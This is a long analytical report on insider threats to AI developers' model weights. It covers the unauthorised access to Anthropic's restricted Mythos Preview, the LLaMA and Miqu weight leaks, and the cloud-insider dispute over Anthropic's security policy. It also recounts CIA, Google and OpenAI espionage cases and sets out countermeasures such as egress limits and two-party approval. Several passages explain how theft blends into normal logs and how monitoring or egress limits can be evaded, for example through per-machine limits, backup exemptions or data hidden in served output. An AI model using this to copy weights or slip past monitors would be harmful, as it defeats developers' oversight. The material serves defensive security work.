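Data contractors are a much larger group. Developers pay them to talk to models and judge the answers, then use the judgements in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises what Anthropic disclosed about them in its August risk report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. Throughout that time, the platforms ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

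Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic concluded that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and logging, so nobody could find a suspicious conversation without going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic later had one of its models search every message people had sent in those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing by others. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. None of this access exposed weights. But when Anthropic published a risk report in February, the filters were still off, and it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

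### How outsiders used Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could strengthen their defences first.

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had been using Anthropic's Mythos model since the day it was announced. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased models. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, and someone working for an Anthropic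 contractor appears to have helped. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It said it acted out of curiosity, and according to Bloomberg it had not used the model for cyberattacks. Knowing the address of a restricted model should not be enough to use it, so the contractor's valid access probably mattered more than guessing the address.

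On 22 April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments. It said it had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. The statement, which appears in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, did not confirm the Discord group, the guessed address or the start date.

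Anthropic gave more detail in its August risk report. According to The Next Web, an outsider told the company in April that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters for biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

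The Next Web does not say whether these contractors belonged to the group that Bloomberg described. The month and the model match, and two weeks is the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's story. The two reports may well describe the same incident, although one involves a key obtained through a flaw and the other a guessed address.

The group used Mythos without authorisation. Anthropic reported that nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes the group as "leaking" Mythos. The incident was still serious because the intruders could have used the model to attack other people's software.

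David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. A calculation like Nevo's supports him. If, for illustration, 2,000 people have access and each has a 0.1 percent chance of sharing it, the chance that nobody shares it is about 14 percent. A developer that approves 50 organisations has little idea how many people it has approved unless it requires each organisation to name them.

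### LLaMA and Miqu, whose weights did get out

Two older cases ended worse for the developers because they had given partners the files themselves.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users copy files from one another, so there was no central site to shut down. Meta asked some websites to remove copies but could not remove those on people's own computers. Within days, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop.

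It is unclear how many researchers had the weights by then. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access, but that figure covers several months and may include requests it turned down. The leak apparently came from someone with an approved copy, whom Meta did not publicly name. When every recipient gets identical files, the developer can't tell from the files whose copy leaked. It can use download records to list suspects, but the list may be very long.

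In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. It performed well enough that people suspected it came from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch described it as a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with selected customers.

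Mistral therefore knew far more about the source of its leak than Meta publicly revealed about LLaMA's, because it had only a few customers to consider and had watermarked the files. Mensch did not explain the watermark or say whether Mistral had identified the customer. In principle, a developer can give each customer a slightly different copy and compare a leaked one with its records. That would point to a customer company, which would still have to work out which employee was responsible.

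Tracing the leak did not recover the weights. Mensch merely suggested, on the page where the files had appeared, that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. Compression to four bits per weight had also made the model easy to carry, since 70 billion weights at that size take up 35 gigabytes and fit on a cheap USB stick.

If Mistral had let the customer use the model only through an API, the employee would have had no files to upload. Some customers insist on their own copy because they don't want to send private data to another company. A developer that agrees has to trust everyone who can read the customer's storage, which can have the same forgotten permissions and wrong settings as the developer's own.

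### Are a cloud provider's staff "insiders"?

Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also develop AI models. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its security policy.

The argument of Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, has four steps:

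1. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic had promised to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. Its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams.
2. The weights sit on servers in many ordinary data centres run by the three companies.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
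4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he complained that Anthropic had promised protection it could not provide.

In May 2025, however, Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that the policy's security standard, ASL-3, had to stop. It defined them as people who had lasting access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. On that reading, staff at a cloud company were outsiders, and the standard had to stop them.

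Two people from Anthropic replied to the post. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including the cloud. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky argued that the May 2025 change put the threat outside the policy's scope. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported a broader reading than Habryka's. He also doubted that these companies had teams dedicated to stealing from partners. At that level of AI ability, his main concern was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

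Habryka objected that this reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka was counting everyone who could reach the machines, which is closer to effective access, while Karnofsky was counting people with approval.

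Later in the discussion, Karnofsky clarified that he had meant only people authorised to access the weights. Anthropic still had to stop attacks by cloud staff who could reach a machine but lacked that authorisation. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' controls.

After that clarification, much of the disagreement was about whether someone with physical access to a server could extract the weights. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no Amazon staff can read customers' data. An outside security firm had reviewed it. Habryka replied that skilled attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such designs. He also pointed to a paper Anthropic had published on what data centres would need to protect weights while a model is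 running, including keeping them encrypted, and took it as a sign that current data centres fell short. Outsiders can't settle the point because Anthropic's contracts and its partners' exact controls aren't public.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic justified the exclusion partly by the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", in a change log that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes. That reason makes little sense if the exclusion also covers the staff of three much larger companies. The definition itself is less clear, since a cloud engineer who can log in to the servers does have access to systems that process weights.

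Karnofsky had said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the new version omitted the disputed passages. The version in force since 8 July does not list the attackers that ASL-3 must stop, define "insider", or mention cloud providers' staff. Anthropic now says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but does not specify whether they have to work against a partner's employees.

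The same document makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even "malicious employees and other insiders" with the highest level of access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. The phrase suggests that some insiders are not employees. Elsewhere the policy counts AI systems as insiders, but contractors are the only people outside the staff whom it names in this context. It also recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced thieves, but companies bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

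## Misuse of valid access that nobody is watching

An employee with permission to read model weights can steal them without breaking into anything. The storage system lets the employee open the files and logs the actions as permitted. A contractor or cloud technician with approved access can do the same.

### Why theft looks like work

An access system has no information about why someone opens a file, so a thief can leave the same log entries as an engineer doing legitimate work.

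| Entry in the log | An engineer's reason | A thief's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a whole checkpoint at 3 a.m. | A training run has crashed | Nobody else is around |
| Copies it to another storage area | The test will run faster there | Fewer people watch that area |
| Compresses it to four bits per weight | The model will be cheaper to run | The file will be easier to carry |
| Deletes the copy two days later | Storage is short | The copy is evidence |

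A two-terabyte download in the middle of the night would be suspicious from a bank clerk, but it can be ordinary work at an AI developer. Training runs go on around the clock, staff get up to fix them, and a single checkpoint can be that large.

Theft is usually easiest to distinguish from legitimate research by where the data goes. A thief has to move a copy of the weights out of the company, which researchers rarely need to do. But the company will see this only if it records such transfers, and by then the thief may have spent weeks preparing in ways that looked normal.

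To catch the thief in time, the company needs a record of what happened, a person or program that checks the record and recognises that something is wrong, and someone who then acts. Organisations have failed at each of these steps.

### The CIA learns of a theft from WikiLeaks

The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is probably the closest parallel to the theft of an AI developer's sensitive tooling, the internal systems that can reach, change or release weights. In both cases, specialists write valuable software on an internal network and need wide access to it for their work.

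On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's tools and released documents about them under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which Senator Ron Wyden later published in redacted form, describes the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force concluded that a CIA employee had taken the data in spring 2016, about a year before the announcement.

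The agency kept the tools on DevLAN, a network for its software developers. The task force called day-to-day security there "woefully lax" and listed several faults:

- Users shared administrator-level passwords, so a log entry under one of those accounts could not show who had used it.
- The agency had not put most of its sensitive tools in separate compartments, so people could reach tools that had nothing to do with their own work.
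- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.
- There were no effective controls on removable media, such as USB drives.
- Nobody monitored what users did, and the servers kept poor records of it.

The first three faults let one person take more data or made it harder to tell who had taken it. The fourth made it easier to carry the data out. Because of the last fault, investigators could say only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A developer with equally poor records could not tell whether it had lost about a third of a compressed copy of a trillion-weight model or 17 full-size copies.

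The CIA discovered the theft only because WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that the agency might still have been unaware of it if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead. A state or rival company that stole model weights would also have strong reason to keep quiet, so a developer that has never noticed a theft can't conclude that none has happened.

DevLAN had passed its official security checks and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. But the requirements for such specialised systems did not include monitoring users, although the CIA already monitored users on its main office network. The task force blamed cultural resistance and decisions about resources for the delay in extending monitoring to these systems. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure. The regular reviews of privileged users also left out the tools' developers.

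The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have DevLAN's "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of all the tools. The folder was better protected, and its several terabytes made it harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published material from an older collection, although Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. This is only an inference from what WikiLeaks released, and WikiLeaks said it was holding back most of its archive. Still, the case suggests that extra protection for the most valuable files can work even on a badly run network.

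In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. According to prosecutors, managers had revoked his administrator privileges after he misused them, but he had secretly kept an administrator session open on a server. He used it to restore his privileges, copy the backups and delete log files. The theft was therefore only partly a misuse of valid access. A list of current permissions could have shown his privileges as revoked while he could still use them, so the agency also needed to monitor his activity.

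### What Jack Teixeira's colleagues saw

People noticed suspicious behaviour by Jack Teixeira months before his arrest. Teixeira was a young airman who maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. His work required a top-secret clearance and a login to the network that US agencies use for their most sensitive intelligence. The login also let him search for and open intelligence reports he did not need for his job.

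From 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified information on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The Air Force inspector general investigated Jack Teixeira's unit and published a report in December 2023. Investigators found that members had failed to respond properly to at least four security incidents, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court describe three occasions when people saw him taking an unusual interest in intelligence.

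| When | What people saw | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | He took notes on classified intelligence | Told him to stop taking notes |
| October 2022 | He asked very specific questions at an intelligence briefing | Told him to stop looking into intelligence and concentrate on his job |
| January 2023 | He was reading intelligence unrelated to his job | Recorded the incident in a memo |

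The supervisors did not know that he was posting the material online. They could also explain each incident as a bored technician's harmless interest in intelligence. The unit encouraged this interest by inviting its computer staff to intelligence briefings so that they would understand its mission. The inspector general thought the briefings gave the staff more classified detail than they needed and made people less willing to question why a colleague wanted to know something.

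Supervisors should have reported the incidents to the responsible security officials, who could have restricted his access and checked what else he had opened. A few members of the unit knew more than the others and deliberately withheld details because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier. The unit also had no system for monitoring printing, and small night crews worked with little supervision.

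CBS News reports that the inspector general held Teixeira solely responsible for the leaks but found that members of his unit had "enabled" them by supervising his access poorly. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

After his arrest, the FBI used existing records of his activity to show that he had opened one document about a day before its contents appeared online. He had also searched classified reports for the word "leak" on the day that newspapers first reported the disclosures. Someone could have found the problem in September 2022 by comparing his reading with his job description.

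A similar case could easily occur at an AI developer. Suppose an administrator who maintains a storage cluster keeps opening the test results of an unreleased model. A colleague who notices may think it's only curiosity, and reporting it could damage a friendship or lead to an investigation of the whole team. Staff are more likely to report such things if they know that security will start by quietly checking the logs rather than accusing anyone.

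### How Google missed 19 months of copying

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents in May 2022. The company discovered the full extent of the copying in December 2023.

According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The pages described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Including documents outside the core of the case, he moved more than 1,000 files with about 14,000 pages, according to government figures reported in Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*.

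That is about 40 pages a day over the year or so of uploads. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, the whole collection would be 1.4 gigabytes, less than 0.3 percent of the size of a half-terabyte model. An alarm set to catch someone copying weights would have missed it, which is one reason know-how is harder to guard than weights.

Ding also disguised his copying. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's documents into the Notes program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. A program that looked for copies of Google's original files leaving the network would have found none.

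While still employed there, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the indictment, Google detected on 2 December 2023, while Ding was in China, that he had uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned later that month.

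On 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his startup. It cut off his access and searched his network activity history, which revealed the uploads going back to May 2022. Security video showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China, so the company's door records, which an investigator might have used to check where he was, were misleading.

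Google's monitoring raised a valid alarm on 2 December, and the older records were available to search. But according to the indictment, Google searched them only after hearing about the conference. Investigators who get such an alarm should review the person's older activity immediately, even if the person has a good explanation, because the alarm may have caught only the latest of many thefts.

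The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced Ding's March 2024 grand jury indictment on four counts of trade secret theft. Prosecutors later expanded the charges. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. It was the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

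Prosecutors have alleged similar thefts by others. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers on charges of conspiring to take secrets from Google and other companies. The engineers allegedly transferred confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran.

### The recording device at OpenAI

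The October 2026 charge against an OpenAI engineer concerns conversations, although prosecutors also allege that he misused the company's files and search tools. The case has not yet been tried.

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. The engineer, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, had no authority to use the room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research and company strategy.

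*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more detail from the complaint. Before the device appeared, the engineer allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of its leaders. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in his bag in another room.

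According to AsiaOne, he allegedly used OpenAI's internal AI tool to search for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Employees ask such tools about rooms, calendars and travel every day, so these questions would have been hard to pick out in a log with thousands of others. They look far more suspicious when considered together with a hidden recorder.

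In November, prosecutors also alleged that the engineer had uploaded some files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). An upload leaves traces that a company can look for, but when someone photographs a screen, the log shows only that they opened a file. Photography is a much smaller risk for weights than for documents, because nobody can photograph hundreds of billions of numbers.

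The engineer is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. But ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reported in October that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. Prosecutors also said he had been days away from fleeing to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a family visit during his paternity leave, and had always planned to return.

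*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that the bond was $1 million and that prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to return him to custody.

In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The alleged searches support this better than the recorder does, because stricter file permissions could have limited what an engineer could learn about executives' travel but would not have kept a device out of a conference room.

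### Who could read OpenAI's code

Several former employees were not surprised by the recording device, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Reuters' sources pointed to the wide access to the main code repository, described earlier, and to OpenAI's research documentation, much of which the company had kept on GitHub and Slack. Some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and took them to top executives and the board.

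OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive material, including the weights, outside the main repository, and that the repository also lacks other critical details of its models. OpenAI and one of the sources said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said he moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work in August.

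The sources are anonymous and some of their complaints are old, so the story is better evidence of how OpenAI used to work than of its current settings. OpenAI's reply also leaves some risk, because code can contain sensitive tooling even when the weights are stored elsewhere. Someone who reads the program that loads a model may learn where the weights are and which service account can open them.

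Wide access also makes monitoring harder. If every engineer can read the whole repository, opening an unfamiliar project is normal behaviour, and an alert for it would fire constantly. Restricting a project to, say, 20 people makes an attempt by anyone else worth investigating.

### Twenty false alarms for one thief

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, all with access to something valuable, and one of them is a thief. A program checks everyone's activity once a week. It has a 90 percent chance of flagging the thief and a 1 percent chance of flagging each honest person.

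Among the 1,999 honest people, it will flag

1,999 × 0.01 ≈ 20.

It will flag 0.9 thieves on average, so there are about 20 false alarms for each true one. The chance that any particular flagged person is the thief is

0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4 percent.

If an investigator needs four hours for each alarm, the false ones take 80 hours a week, or two people's full-time work. There would be more than 1,000 false alarms a year. After the first few hundred, the investigators will probably spend less time on each and accept the first reasonable answer they hear.

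The developer could try to improve the alarm. For a flagged person to have an even chance of being the thief, the alarm would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,200 honest people each week. That would be very difficult in a company where people legitimately copy huge files at night.

Another approach is to require two warning signs, such as an unusually large copy and an unusual destination. If each sign has the same 90 percent detection rate and 1 percent false alarm rate, and the two are independent, expected false alarms fall to 0.2 a week and the chance of catching the thief falls to 81 percent. The real reduction in false alarms would be smaller, because warning signs often occur together for innocent reasons. For example, a researcher with a deadline may copy more data than usual and use an unfamiliar cluster because the normal one is full.

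### Why monitoring works better with fewer people

Reducing the number of people with access cuts false alarms even if the program doesn't improve. The table uses the same alarm and the hypothetical developer from earlier, where 283 people had a path to the weights. The developer could cut that number to 33, and had approved only 15. The last column assumes that the thief is one of the people who still have access.

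| People with access | False alarms a year | Hours a week spent on them | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,040 | 80 | 4 percent |
| 283 | 147 | 11 | 24 percent |
| 33 | 17 | 1.3 | 74 percent |
| 15 | 7 | 0.6 | 87 percent |

The last column may be too optimistic. If the developer removes access from most of its staff, the thief will probably be among those who lose it. If each person has a one in 2,000 chance of being a thief, the chance that a flagged person is guilty stays at about 4 percent whatever the size of the group. But spies may concentrate on recruiting the few people who still have access, which would raise that chance.

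The reduction in work does not depend on that assumption. With seven false alarms a year, an investigator can spend two days on each, reading months of old logs and talking to colleagues. With more than a thousand, each alarm can get only a brief check, which a thief has a good chance of passing.

A small group also allows much simpler alarms. If most staff can only run a model, and service accounts handle the normal loading and saving, people will rarely need to open the weight files themselves. The developer can then check every time a person does, instead of having to decide whether a copy was unusually large or made at an unusual hour, both of which a patient thief can avoid.

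For each of these occasions, the investigator needs to know what the person was working on and whether it required the files. Someone who runs the project can usually answer within minutes. The person who opened the files should not be the one to answer, since a thief will have an explanation ready, as Ding apparently did. The people being monitored should also be unable to change the logs, or a thief with administrator access could delete the entry before anyone sees it.

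## Controls that limit who can copy or change weights

A developer should first arrange the work so that few people need to open the weight files, because this makes monitoring much easier.

### Fewer copies in one place

Every copy of the weights has its own permissions and logs. A developer with copies in twelve places has twelve access lists to check, and it may not know about every copy. OpenAI found another checkpoint six days after it had locked down the rest of the model's family in July.

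RAND recommends moving all copies of the weights onto a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. When the training program saves a checkpoint there, the storage system can record who owns it and when to delete it. Other programs read the checkpoint from central storage instead of keeping their own copies.

The developer can also encrypt each checkpoint and keep the keys in a separate system. A forgotten backup is then useless to anyone without the key, and destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends encrypting backups as well as the main files.

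Central storage also helps prevent tampering. The system can block all changes to a finished checkpoint and record its hash, a short number calculated from the file. If any weight changes, so does the hash. The program that serves the model loads only files whose hash matches the record. Anyone who wants to alter the weights must therefore alter the record too, so different people should control the weights and the record.

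Teams tend to make new copies of the weights after old ones are removed. For example, a team on a distant cluster saves a local copy because loading two terabytes over the network takes too long, and another team makes a compressed version for quick tests. Once the immediate need has passed, neither team has a reason to remember its copy. The scheduler can delete local copies when a job ends.

### Running a model without reading its files

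Most staff only need to run a model, so the developer can let only a loading program with its own service account read the weight files. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 for research tools that give no direct access to weights. With such tools, a thief who steals a researcher's password can use the model but cannot copy its weights.

Research on a model's internals is harder to handle this way, because the researcher may need to see some of the weights or the numbers that pass between layers. The tool can return these in small pieces and limit how many a person gets. If each request returns at most 20 kilobytes, copying one terabyte takes at least 50 million requests. That would take 19 months at one request a second, but 137 years at 1,000 requests a day.

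According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company allows only authorised staff to use interfaces to the parameters of unreleased models, rate-limits those interfaces, and regularly reviews who has access.

These tools can become less safe as people change them. An engineer might add a debugging option that saves a whole layer to a file, or raise the cap for one experiment and never lower it again. If 200 people use the tool to run the model, either change could let all of them copy the weights. New features therefore need the same review as new permissions.

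### Access that expires by default

A few engineers will still have to open the weight files, for example to find out why a checkpoint is damaged. The developer can give them access for a few hours at a time.

Fifteen people with permanent access to the weights hold it for a combined 131,400 hours a year. If each of them needs the weights for four hours twice a month, granting access only for those periods cuts the total to 1,440 hours, about 1 percent. Most of the time nobody would have access, so a stolen password alone would usually not be enough to reach the weights.

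OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a service called AccessManager that sends each access request to the approvers named in company policy. Permissions for sensitive resources, including storage that holds weights, expire unless renewed.

The system must also end any session still open when a permission expires, or it leaves the gap that Joshua Schulte used at the CIA. Expiry has no effect on copies that somebody has already made.

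Time limits on access usually weaken through small changes made for convenience. Someone extends a four-hour limit to thirty days, or writes a script that renews the permission every night. Administrators may exempt service accounts because they fear an expired permission will stop a training run. A developer can watch for this by tracking the average length of permissions and the number that have no end date.

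### Two-party authorization

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls that require an employee who wants access to weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Because a second person must approve, an outsider who has taken over one account needs another, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague.

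How much this helps depends on the group's size. The table uses Nevo's illustrative figure again, a 2 percent chance that any given person would leak the weights, and assumes that everyone in the group can both request and approve access.

| People in the group | Chance that at least one would leak | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26 percent | 4 percent |
| 33 | 49 percent | 14 percent |
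| 283 | over 99 percent | 98 percent |

The last column is calculated on the assumptions that any two willing people would find each other, which overstates the risk, and that honest approvers never make mistakes, which understates it. The rule removes most of the risk when 15 people have access but very little when 283 do, so a developer can't use it as a substitute for reducing access.

The approver sees the request but not what the person does with the files afterwards. Approvers can also fall into the habit of approving every request, like managers who confirm every permission in an access review. A security team can test them by occasionally submitting a request that they should refuse. It should also check how many people can approve requests, since adding approvers is an easy way to shorten the queue.

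Two-party authorization applies most directly to the "sophisticated insiders" described earlier, who can request temporary access to systems that process weights. It may well stop some of them, although Anthropic did not promise this in its 2025 standard.

### A separate identity for each job

Service accounts need equally narrow permissions, or an engineer who cannot open the weight files can submit a job that opens them. The scheduler can create an identity for each job, allow it to read one named checkpoint from certain machines, and delete the identity when the job ends. An attacker who hijacks an evaluation job can then read only that checkpoint instead of the whole store. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid static or persistent credentials, which would keep working after the job ended.

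Engineers usually set up a job by copying the settings of an old one that works, so one broad template can give hundreds of jobs permissions they don't need, even though every job has its own name in the logs. A developer can counter this by making a narrow template the default and requiring approval when a job needs more permissions.

A separate identity also can't help if the approved job's own code copies the weights. The developer has to control who can change that code and where the job can send data.

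### How an egress limit slows a thief

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. It works well for weights because they are much larger than most things a company sends out. At one gigabit a second, one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to copy. Compressing a model from 16 bits to 4 bits per weight cuts the copying time to a quarter.

| Limit | One terabyte of weights | The same model compressed to 250 gigabytes |
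|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

The transfer limit has to be low enough that copying the weights takes longer than detecting the theft. In OpenAI's July incident, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, a thief could move 2.5 terabytes at one gigabit a second, but only 20 gigabytes, or 8 percent of the compressed model, at one megabyte a second. Google took 19 months to find out about Linwei Ding's copying. Over that period, even a thief limited to 10 kilobytes a second could take 500 gigabytes, enough for two compressed copies.

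A misapplied limit or an exemption can speed up theft much more than compression does. If the developer applies a limit of 10 kilobytes a second to each of 1,000 machines instead of to the whole network, the machines can together send out a terabyte in 28 hours. If it exempts a weekly backup that runs for an hour at one gigabit a second, a thief who can use the backup can take 450 gigabytes each time, which is enough for the whole compressed model.

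A company that sells access to its model has to let the model's answers leave its network. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, sends out about 4 megabytes of text every second. A thief who could hide data in 1 percent of that traffic would have the compressed model in 72 days. Training clusters don't serve customers, so their limits on outbound data can be much lower.

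These figures do not apply to someone who carries the weights out of the building. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second can store the full terabyte in about 17 minutes. Developers therefore also need locked machine rooms, disabled ports and a reliable way to destroy old drives.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary. Setting them had required it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected to lower the limits enough over time to make stealing a model unnoticed very difficult, but said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

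For stronger security, RAND suggests physical limits on bandwidth. An administrator can raise a software limit for a large transfer and forget to lower it, but cannot make a slow cable carry more data. RAND also suggests completely isolated networks for training and research. Anthropic thought in 2025 that it might eventually need such networks, but in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as it stood in May 2026, it doubted that they were feasible within the next one to two years.

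### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can multiply by them. An administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap:

1. The machine receives the weights in encrypted form.
2. Its chip sends a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running.
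3. A separate key service compares the statement with a list of approved chips and software, and releases the key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the machine's other software cannot read.

This would be especially useful on a cloud provider's machines, because the provider's administrators could maintain them without seeing the weights. It would not stop approved software from leaking the weights through a flaw, and Habryka's objection about attackers with physical access would still apply.

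RAND found strong industry support for confidential computing but ranked it as harder to introduce than its other urgent recommendations. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes how new hardware could keep weights encrypted until chips load them and allow only an authorised party's chips to decrypt them. OpenAI's current framework mentions encryption in storage and in transit, but not in use.

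A list of approved software can grow like a list of approved people. Someone adds a version with debugging switched on to find a fault, or leaves an old version on the list after its flaws become known. Each entry should have an owner and an expiry date.

### Emergency access with later review

Sometimes an engineer can't wait for approval. If a training run on 10,000 chips stops at 3 a.m. and each chip costs $2 an hour, every idle hour costs $20,000. Without an official way to get in quickly, somebody will probably keep a password with broad access for emergencies or open the weights folder to the whole company.

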